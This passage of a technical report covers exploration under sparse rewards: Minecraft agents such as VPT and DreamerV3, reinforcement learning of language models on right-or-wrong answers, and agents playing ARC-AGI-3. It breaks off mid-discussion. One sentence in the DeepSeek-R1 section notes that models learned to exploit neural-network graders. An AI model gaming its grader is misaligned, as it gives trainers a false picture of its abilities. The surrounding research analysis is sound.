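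Proficient players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that even a player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. An agent that pressed the button with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, the same as on a 60-step combination lock. The last stage is the longest, since people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making the iron pickaxe.

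Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, proposed a contest to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. Entrants received more than 60 million recorded pairs of a game state and a human action, and their agents could practise only a limited amount. The organisers' *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond, though *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) credits many teams with great progress. Because recordings and practice were both limited, the result doesn't show which of the two the agents lacked. Baker and colleagues cite later systems that learned from demonstrations and, with simplified controls, found diamonds in about 0.1 percent of 15-minute episodes.

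### Learning from 70,000 hours of video

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) used far more human play. People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed. VPT fills in the missing actions:

1. Hired players play the game while software records their keys and mouse movements. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, the researchers train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the action at each frame from the frames before and after it.
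2. This network labels about 70,000 hours of online video, which the researchers filtered from 270,000 hours.
3. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the labelled video, and then again on videos of the first minutes of a new game.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the cloned policy.

Inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one, because later frames show what the player did. The network identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly and needed about a hundredth as much data as cloning. Around 100 hours of recordings, costing roughly $2,000, would have worked almost as well.

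Imitation alone worked poorly, as it had in Montezuma's Revenge, where the cloned policies' errors compounded. After the first round of cloning, the policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the hired players made 5.44. After the second round, it made 2.5 times as many tables but had learned no new skills.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning for about 1.4 million episodes of ten minutes each, from several starting points:

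| Starting policy | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; never reliably collects logs |
| Cloned from the online video | Gets as far as iron ore and furnaces, but never smelts iron |
| Cloned again on early-game video | Iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, diamond in almost 20 percent, diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent |
| The same, with no penalty for departing from the cloned policy | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

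Human players given ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe obtained an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of episodes, a diamond in 15 percent and the diamond pickaxe in 12 percent. The agent matched or beat them on items up to and including the diamond but was much worse at making the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. Each of the agent's results comes from a single training run.

The penalty in the last row of the table measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from the cloned policy:

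penalty = ρ · KL( π_cloned ‖ π )

The penalty keeps the agent from forgetting skills it can't use yet. An agent still learning to chop trees gets no reward for knowing how to use a furnace, so without the penalty it forgets that skill before it ever has any iron. The penalty also replaces the usual bonus for random behaviour. When the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, it does what a human player would probably do, which is much more likely to lead to new situations than random key presses. The weight ρ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05 percent after each round of training. After 4,000 rounds it is about 0.03, which leaves the agent fairly free to depart from human habits.

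### What VPT was paid for

The agent earned rewards for 15 kinds of item. To set these rewards, the researchers listed everything a player needs to make a diamond pickaxe, then added coal, torches and some spare logs.

| Items, with the largest number rewarded | Points |
|---|---|
| Logs (8), planks (20), sticks (16), crafting table (1), wooden pickaxe (1), cobblestone (11), stone pickaxe (1), furnace (1) | 1 for the full number of each |
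| Coal (5), torches (16) | 2 for the full number of each |
| Iron ore (3), iron ingots (3), iron pickaxe (1) | 4 for the full number of each |
| Diamonds (no limit) | 8/3 per diamond |
| Diamond pickaxes (no limit) | 8 per pickaxe |

A single log is therefore worth 1/8 of a point, and an agent that collects everything short of a diamond earns 24 points.

### DreamerV3: practising in a learned model

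DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, used no human play at all. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe an agent that learns to predict the game and then trains its policy on those predictions. Four steps run side by side:

1. The agent plays Minecraft and stores what it observes.
2. A *world model* compresses each observation into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode goes on, and to reconstruct the original image from the code.
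3. Starting from stored moments, the policy acts inside the world model for about 16 steps, without touching the game.
4. A critic estimates the rewards beyond those steps, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher predicted returns.

The world model can learn from every frame, including the thousands that earn no reward. In tests on 14 tasks that removed parts of the training signal, performance depended more on reconstructing observations than on predicting rewards. Once the agent has found a reward, it can also practice reaching it many times in the model. But DreamerV3 has no bonus for novelty, only a small one for varied actions, so it still has to come across its first diamond in the real game.

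In the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the agent earns 1 point the first time it obtains each of 12 items in an episode. The items are logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The agent also loses 0.01 points for each heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 for each one it recovers.

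The agent needs these intermediate points because its discount factor is 0.997, which, by the rule of thumb used for Skiing, suits delays of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. A diamond 10,000 steps away is discounted to about a ten-trillionth of its value, too little to teach the agent to chop trees. It learns to chop them because logs and planks earn points of their own.

Ten DreamerV3 agents each trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they obtained one in only 0.4 percent of their 30-minute episodes. Three standard algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, never found any. Their average returns were 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3.

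Even PPO reached about five milestones from scratch, while VPT's agent with random weights earned almost no reward after roughly 140 times as much play. The difference in controls is the most likely reason. DreamerV3 and the algorithms tested beside it could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game, so they didn't have to hold a button for hundreds of steps. They also received exact counts of the items they held. VPT's agent saw only the screen and had to drag items around the crafting menu with a mouse.

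### Dreamer 4: no practice in the game

Practising in the real environment can be slow or dangerous for a robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded play by the players hired for OpenAI's project.

A much larger world model first learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. The agent then uses cloning to learn 20 subtasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace, and learns to predict a reward of 1 or 0 for each. The recordings list game events, which show when a player completed a subtask. Finally, the policy trains inside the world model, starting from recorded moments. As in VPT, a penalty keeps it close to the cloned policy. Without the penalty, it could learn tricks that work only in the model, which can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds and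 sometimes blurs or changes items in the inventory.

During the test, the agent also followed a fixed list of 25 prompts that told it which subtask to attempt next. The table shows how often different versions obtained each item, in percent of 1,000 hour-long episodes:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning from scratch, with prompts | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
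| Cloning from a pretrained vision-language model, with prompts | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Cloning from the world model, no prompts | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cloning from the world model, with prompts | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 (the same, plus practice in the world model) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Practice in the world model raised the success rate for making an iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29 percent, and only the agent that had practised there found diamonds. It found them in seven episodes, so the true rate could easily be half or double the observed rate. The prompts made an even larger difference, since an agent cloned from the same world model almost never made an iron pickaxe without them. Dreamer 4 thus needed no practice in the game, but a person had already worked out the order of the steps.

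Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's cloned policy with 100 times less data. The factor of 100 is based on all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected, but Baker and colleagues trained the policy on about 70,000 of them, which makes the ratio closer to 30.

### Comparing the three

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 1,962 hours with recorded actions, about 70,000 hours of online video | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
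| Practice in the game | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Reward | 15 kinds of item, later ones worth more | 12 items at 1 point each, small terms for health | 1 or 0 for each of 20 subtasks |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | One-step crafting, faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Episode length in tests | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.7 percent |

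VPT has by far the highest success rate, despite having the shortest episodes, but it also used the most human play and the most practice, so the figures can't show whether video or a world model works better. An agent could in principle use both, and Dreamer 4 partly does.

VPT's control run is the best evidence that an agent needs prior knowledge for this task. An agent that started from random weights had the same controls and rewards as the successful one, but it failed at the first item. That result covers only that algorithm and amount of training, with mouse and keyboard controls. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can do without human recordings if the controls are simpler, but it still relied on human knowledge of Minecraft. Its 12 milestones were chosen by hand, so the agent never had to discover that a furnace is worth building. Dreamer 4 is weaker evidence about exploration because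 it learned from recordings of players who had already found the diamonds.

### Are milestone rewards still sparse?

The rewards in both projects are sparse by the usual definition. DreamerV3 can earn at most 12 milestone points in an episode of up to 36,000 steps, an average of one every 3,000 steps over a full-length episode. Baker and colleagues call their own reward sparse for the same reason, and deceptive in places. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to its next points is to dig straight down for cobblestone, but this leaves the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe on the surface.

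A milestone reward is still much easier to learn from than an outcome reward for the diamond alone, just as a point for each correct press made the combination lock easy to open. The benefit is smaller in Minecraft because its milestones are much further apart than single button presses, but they break one search of 24,000 actions into about a dozen shorter ones. All three projects rewarded intermediate items or subtasks, so none shows that an agent can learn to find diamonds from the diamond reward alone.

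### When the agent already knows the recipes

Pretraining gives language models a good deal of information about Minecraft before they start to play, and recent agents built on them get much further. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a group of agents finished the game, a considerably harder task than mining a diamond. The agents acted by writing 2,783 programs instead of pressing keys.

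*EviCraft* (2026) tested how much such agents depend on information that a player could not see. When limited to what they had perceived, several smaller models made an iron pickaxe in 82 to 92 percent of runs but reached a diamond in only 32 to 40 percent. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72 percent. When the smaller models could read the game's internal state, they reached a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of runs.

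These rates are not comparable with VPT's 20 percent, because the language models did not have to learn the game from its rewards. But they suggest that an agent that knows the recipes can do most of the task up to the iron pickaxe, and that the remaining difficulty is finding hidden ore. More time helped only moderately with that search. Doubling the playing time of DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, one of the smaller models, raised its diamond rate from 32 to 46 percent.

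## Language models trained on right-or-wrong answers

Prior knowledge lets language models learn from one of the sparsest rewards in use, much as knowing the recipes in advance helps them play Minecraft. The model reads a mathematics problem and writes an answer that may be thousands of words long. A checking program then awards 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Each action is the choice of the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. A policy that chose at random would produce a particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so training on this reward starts with a *base model* rather than random weights. The base model has already learned to predict text from a large part of the internet.

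### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning first. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program grades the answers by comparing the final result with the known one or, for coding problems, by running tests.
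3. For each question, the algorithm compares the reward of every answer with the average of its group.
4. It makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The *advantage* of answer i, which sets the direction and strength of the push, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

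If 8 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each, so a rare success has a large effect. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so unnecessary steps in a correct answer also become more likely, as with REINFORCE.

As in VPT, a penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from a reference model. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so over the whole run the model could move a long way from where it started.

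The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average success rate per attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0 percent instead of 77.9, following the first version of DeepSeek's paper. When the researchers took the model's most common answer from several attempts at each question, the success rate was 86.7 percent.

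The answers also became much longer during training, and the model increasingly went back to check its own steps, although the reward did not directly depend on either. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, which the reward did not penalize.

The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek graded by fixed rules because models had learned to exploit neural networks used as graders, a problem discussed in the section on coding tasks.

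### When every answer is wrong

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. (With DeepSeek's extra term, such a group could still teach the model to use the markers.) For a model that solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains no correct one is

(1 − p)ᴳ

With a success rate of 1 percent and eight attempts, this is 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent.

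| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1 percent | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1 percent | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups help, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. For an even chance of at least one correct answer, a model needs 69 attempts if its success rate is 1 percent and 693 if it is 0.1 percent.

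A model that always solved half of its questions and never solved the other half would average 50 percent, yet no group would produce a gradient. Real training sets contain many questions that the model never solves. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics collection, and it found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. Some training methods discard groups whose rewards are all the same. This avoids wasted computation, but the model gets no further practice on those problems.

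### What pretraining supplies

R1-Zero could learn because its base model already solved about one AIME problem in six before reinforcement learning began. The base model had *coverage*, meaning it gave good solutions a reasonable probability.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that coverage limits how cheaply a model can learn. Their learner can do two things, both of which they count. It can draw answers from the model, which takes computation, and it can have an answer graded, which takes data. Its aim is a policy π with the highest value of

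average reward − β · KL( π ‖ base model )

where β sets how strongly the policy should stay close to the base model. If π* is the best such policy, the coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any answer:

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

Here x is a question and y an answer. With right-or-wrong rewards and a base model that solves a single question with probability p, π* multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which works out as

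C = 1 / ( p + (1 − p) · e^(−1/β) )

For β = 0.05, C is about 100 if the base model succeeds 1 percent of the time and about 1,000 if it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. In both cases, the learner has to draw roughly C answers before it sees a correct one. If β is 0.5 and the success rate is 1 percent, C falls to about 7, because the best policy stays close to the base model and is also wrong most of the time.

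By the theorem, the learner must draw at least about C answers, or e^(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the highest possible reward. Far fewer answers may need grading. An earlier algorithm needs about d²/ε² graded answers, however poor the coverage, where d is the number of features that describe an answer and ε is the permitted shortfall. A well-designed learner can therefore reduce the amount of grading, which matters if experts do it by hand. This helps little on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, where most of the computation goes into generating the answers.

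The proof assumes that every policy the learner considers is the base model reweighted by a simple function of the d features, which is similar to retraining only the last layer of a network. It also assumes that the best policy is among these and that the learner can use the model only by drawing answers from it. Under further assumptions, a learner that can also branch off from partial answers needs good coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. On the combination lock, a base model that gets each of 20 button presses right half the time has a coverage coefficient of about a million for the whole sequence and 2 for each press.

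In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by training models to produce a particular line from a film, rewarding only the complete line. A model that already produced the line about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5 percent of the time never learned it. Because the models also differ in size, the comparison doesn't establish a threshold between these rates, and any threshold would presumably change with a longer run or a larger batch. The team got more convincing evidence by using supervised training to raise or lower the probability of the line in advance. Models with a raised probability learned quickly, and those with a probability near zero failed.

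Clay and colleagues stress that this limit applies only to sparse rewards. When they rewarded the model for getting closer to the target, letter by letter, it could learn a line that it had almost no chance of producing at first. But a designer must already know the answer to write such a reward.

### How much one grade can teach

A single right-or-wrong grade carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the grade carries on average

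−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50 percent. At 10 percent it is 0.47 bits and at 1 percent about 0.08, because the model nearly always fails and another failure reveals almost nothing.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model learns from every token it predicts. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can already guess most of the text, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and get at most one bit of information about whether its answer was right. Pretraining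 therefore supplies about 30,000 times as much information per token, or about 3 million times as much when a task takes a million tokens.

Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects its developers never had in mind. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will have a narrower effect, making the model very good at the tasks chosen for training but improving it less at others.

He raises several objections himself. The figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb everything pretraining offers. Graders could award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

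A reward that carries little information is much less of a handicap when coverage is good, as R1-Zero's results illustrate. Its 5.3 million answers yielded at most one bit each about correctness, or less than 0.7 megabytes in total. With that feedback, the model went from solving one AIME problem in six to more than three in four. This is far too little information to teach mathematics from nothing, but picking out an approach that the model already uses once in 1,000 attempts takes only about 10 bits.

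A constant inefficiency would increase the computation this kind of training needs, but it would not make the returns diminish any faster. They would diminish faster only if the information per token kept falling during training, which is likely when answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much computation allows only 10 times as many steps.

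Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, looks at results instead of upper limits. Using published benchmark scores for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of giving a model 100 times more computation when it answers questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. This reply addresses Ord's estimate more than the earlier argument about bits.

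### Training on problems the model never solves

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* reports the graph-search experiment described at the start of this report, where four training methods never earned a reward. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. As a remedy, the researchers made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points, and kept the reward and the learning algorithm the same. The model eventually learned the hard problems as well.

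Two other kinds of easy problem did not help. On problems with two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten branches. On problems with five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. An easy problem was useful only if solving it required the same procedure as the hard one.

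Qu and colleagues came to a more pessimistic conclusion about easy problems. They trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, either alone or with 256 problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. With the easier problems, it made faster progress on the hard ones at first but ended up solving fewer of them. The researchers attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't. In a test with only two problems, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, but the model still learned the hard problem more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone.

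Two differences between the tasks help reconcile the results. Easy and hard graph problems differ only in size, while two mathematics problems may have no method in common. The hard graph problems were also harder than the hard mathematics problems. Training on the hard problems alone made no progress in the graph task, but in mathematics it eventually produced correct answers to about 6 percent of them, so there was some progress for the easy problems to disrupt.

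The usual ways to encourage exploration failed on the hard mathematics problems too. A bonus for varied tokens made the model's output increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts did worse than ordinary training, because that reward is also zero when every attempt fails.

Qu and colleagues propose POPE, which gives the model the beginning of a known solution and tells it to continue from there. The backward algorithm earlier used partial solutions as starting points in Montezuma's Revenge. Starting partway through is easier with text, because a model can continue from any piece of writing without a simulator that saves states.

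The model practises on the hard problems both with and without this help. It never trains to reproduce the given solution, and only its own continuations earn rewards. Qu and colleagues found that what it learns with help carries over to solving the problems unaided. They suggest that a model that often backtracks and revises its approach reaches similar intermediate points by itself and can then continue from them.

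POPE solved about 10 percent more of the hard training problems than standard training, where a problem counts as solved if one of 16 attempts succeeded. On recent competition problems, the best results were 58 percent for a single attempt and 83 percent for 16 attempts, compared with 48 and 77 percent for the base model. POPE needs a solution to every hard problem, so it can't be used for problems that nobody has solved.

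*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) compared eleven methods on a pool of 20,830 mathematics problems with pictures. The 2-billion-parameter base model solved them in 3.6 percent of attempts.

Fu used groups of four answers. At the start of training, 85 to 97 percent of these groups contained no correct answer. The formula above gives 86 percent if all problems are equally hard, and a higher percentage if their difficulty varies.

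Some methods gave the model part of a written solution as a hint. Others used a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, as a teacher that scored every token. The rest trained a critic to predict the reward from a partial answer. The table shows percent accuracy for eight of the conditions on 800 unseen problems from the same hard pool and on DynaMath, a separate collection.

| Training | Hard pool | DynaMath |
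|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | 25.8 |
| GRPO alone | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| GRPO with hints, gradually withdrawn | 51.4 | 31.2 |
| GRPO with a teacher, gradually withdrawn | 49.6 | 30.6 |
| GRPO with hints and a teacher | 49.4 | 30.8 |
| Teacher only, no reward | 40.5 | 29.1 |
| Critic that predicts a single number | 39.2 | 27.0 |
| Critic that predicts a probability for each range of values | 53.6 | 31.9 |

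Hints, a temporary teacher and a well-designed critic all helped, but combining hints with a teacher brought no further improvement. Fu suggests that hints and the teacher remove the same early obstacle. The model that only imitated its teacher could not learn to outperform it.

GRPO alone also did surprisingly well on the hard pool. Each step covered 256 problems, so even if 97 percent of the groups produced no gradient, about eight still did, and that number grows as the model improves.

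Fu trained each method only once, and the gap between GRPO with and without hints on DynaMath is about 18 of 477 problems, so the ranking among the better methods could easily change in a second run.

### New solutions or better odds

A model that improves in this way may have discovered new solutions, or it may have become more likely to give solutions it could already produce, which researchers call *sharpening*. To distinguish the two possibilities, they use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For one problem with success rate p, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

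Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves five of them 80 percent of the time and the other five never:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems in total.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems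 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent with one attempt (pass@1) but steadily fell with 256 attempts (pass@256).

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. To check, the researchers read the base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level set and 5 of 6 from the AIME. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where it is hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

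Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. The answers were quite likely, which suggests that the base model could already produce them, but this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Groups in which every answer is wrong produce no gradient, and they probably explain the lost solutions. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, only about 4 percent of groups of eight attempts produce a gradient for it. Between those groups, updates from easier problems keep changing the model, and no update reinforces the rare solution.

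Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports the opposite result after much longer training on a wider range of tasks. Its model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that training with a curriculum produces gains beyond the base model.

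The loss at high k also seems to be avoidable. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for answers that differ from the others in their group. They represent each answer by a vector h, an average of the model's internal activations, and pay

bonus = β · hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ adds up the vectors' products with themselves over the group, plus a small constant, and β now sets the size of the bonus. If seven of eight answers have the same vector and the eighth points in an unrelated direction, the seven get about β/7 each and the eighth gets about β. Like the novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, this favours whatever is unfamiliar. It also produces a gradient when every answer is wrong, although that gradient leads towards variety and not necessarily towards a solution.

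The model trained with ordinary GRPO fell behind its base model when both were allowed many attempts per problem (high k), as Yue and colleagues had found. Adding the bonus removed this deficit. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. These results come from fairly small models. They show mainly that the bonus preserves and extends variety, and are weaker evidence that it produces entirely new methods of reasoning.

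The graph-search task is a clearer counterexample to the idea that training can only sharpen. The base model never solved the version with ten branches. After training only on five-branch problems, with only right-or-wrong rewards, it solved about 65 percent of the ten-branch problems. It probably combined steps it could already perform, such as following a branch and backtracking, into a procedure it had never carried out in full.

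Whether such a procedure counts as new depends partly on the definition. A base model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce almost any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to numbers of attempts that are practical today, such as 128 or 1,024. If a base model would need a billion attempts to produce a solution, it can't produce that solution in practice. Training that makes the solution common has therefore added something, even if it did so by raising a tiny probability.

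## Unfamiliar games: exploration by language-model agents

A language model can also explore an unfamiliar game without updating its weights. It can try an action, look at the result and change its plan. What it learns has to fit in its notes or in the text it can still see, and it has to start again in the next game. One of the main tests of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

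### Games without instructions

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The player receives a reward only when it completes a level.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation tried to keep learned knowledge out of the games. The games have no letters or numbers, no conventions such as green meaning "go", and no pictures of familiar objects like the keys and ladders in Montezuma's Revenge. Players can still rely on very general assumptions, for example that objects persist and bounce off each other.

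The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and random play occasionally completes it. The foundation ran up to a million random actions per game to check that random play never completed a later level.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Humans therefore solve 100 percent of the games only in the sense that some people finished each one, and a typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the 25 public games.

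### Counting actions

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people who were also new to the game:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median number for the people who completed the level. An agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1 percent. A cap limits the credit for beating the human number. Official runs stop the agent after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4 percent.

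Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29 percent. An agent that finishes all six with twice as many actions as people scores only 25 percent.

Reasoning between actions is free. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, whatever it spends on computation.

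### A map of every screen

The first successful agents were not language models. In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a preview contest with six games, three of them hidden from the entrants. It ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58 percent and completed 18 levels. During play, it trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, a signal that occurs far more often than completing a level.

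Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, used no learning at all. Their agent builds a map in which each distinct screen is a point and each action is an arrow to the screen that followed. It works as follows:

1. Divide the screen into regions of a single colour, and hide anything that looks like a status bar.
2. In games with clicking, treat each region as one possible click. Sort the regions into five groups by how much they look like buttons.
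3. If the current screen has an untried action in the most promising group, try it.
4. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a screen that has one. If there is none, move on to the next group.

The same rule opened the 20-step combination lock in 21 episodes. Hiding the status bar matters because the bar counts down the steps left before the level restarts, which would make the same position look like a new state on every visit. Grouping pixels into regions also helps, since a game with clicking otherwise has 4,096 actions on every screen.

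The six games have 52 levels in total. The table shows how many each method completed:

| Method | Hidden games | Public games |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, 4,000 per game | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 writing programs, about 4,000 actions per game | 5 | not reported |
| Graph explorer, 4,000 actions per game | 10 | 9 |
| Graph explorer, full eight-hour run | 16 | 14 |

GPT-4.1, a language model from April 2025, did no better than random play. That result comes from a single run, so the one-level difference from random play means little, but the graph explorer's lead is clear. In the official contest, the explorer completed only 12 hidden levels and came third. When an action restarted the level, a bug kept the explorer from recording that it had tried that action, so it sometimes repeated the same action endlessly.

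The explorer failed on levels with too many possible screens to map. It also needs games where the same action always has the same result and nothing relevant is hidden. It would get very few points under the 2026 scoring because it often needed thousands of actions, and an official run ends after 250 if people need 50 for the level.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

Frontier language models could hardly play the games at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists 0.37 percent as the best score at the March release, when the foundation compared agents with the second-best of ten players. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses the median instead and ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 percent.

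The next table gives scores on the 55 games that the foundation keeps private for testing commercial models. A *harness* is the software that passes screens to the model and actions back to the game. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July record, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the two September results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
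| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Why 99.9 percent is a different measurement

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI examined the problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

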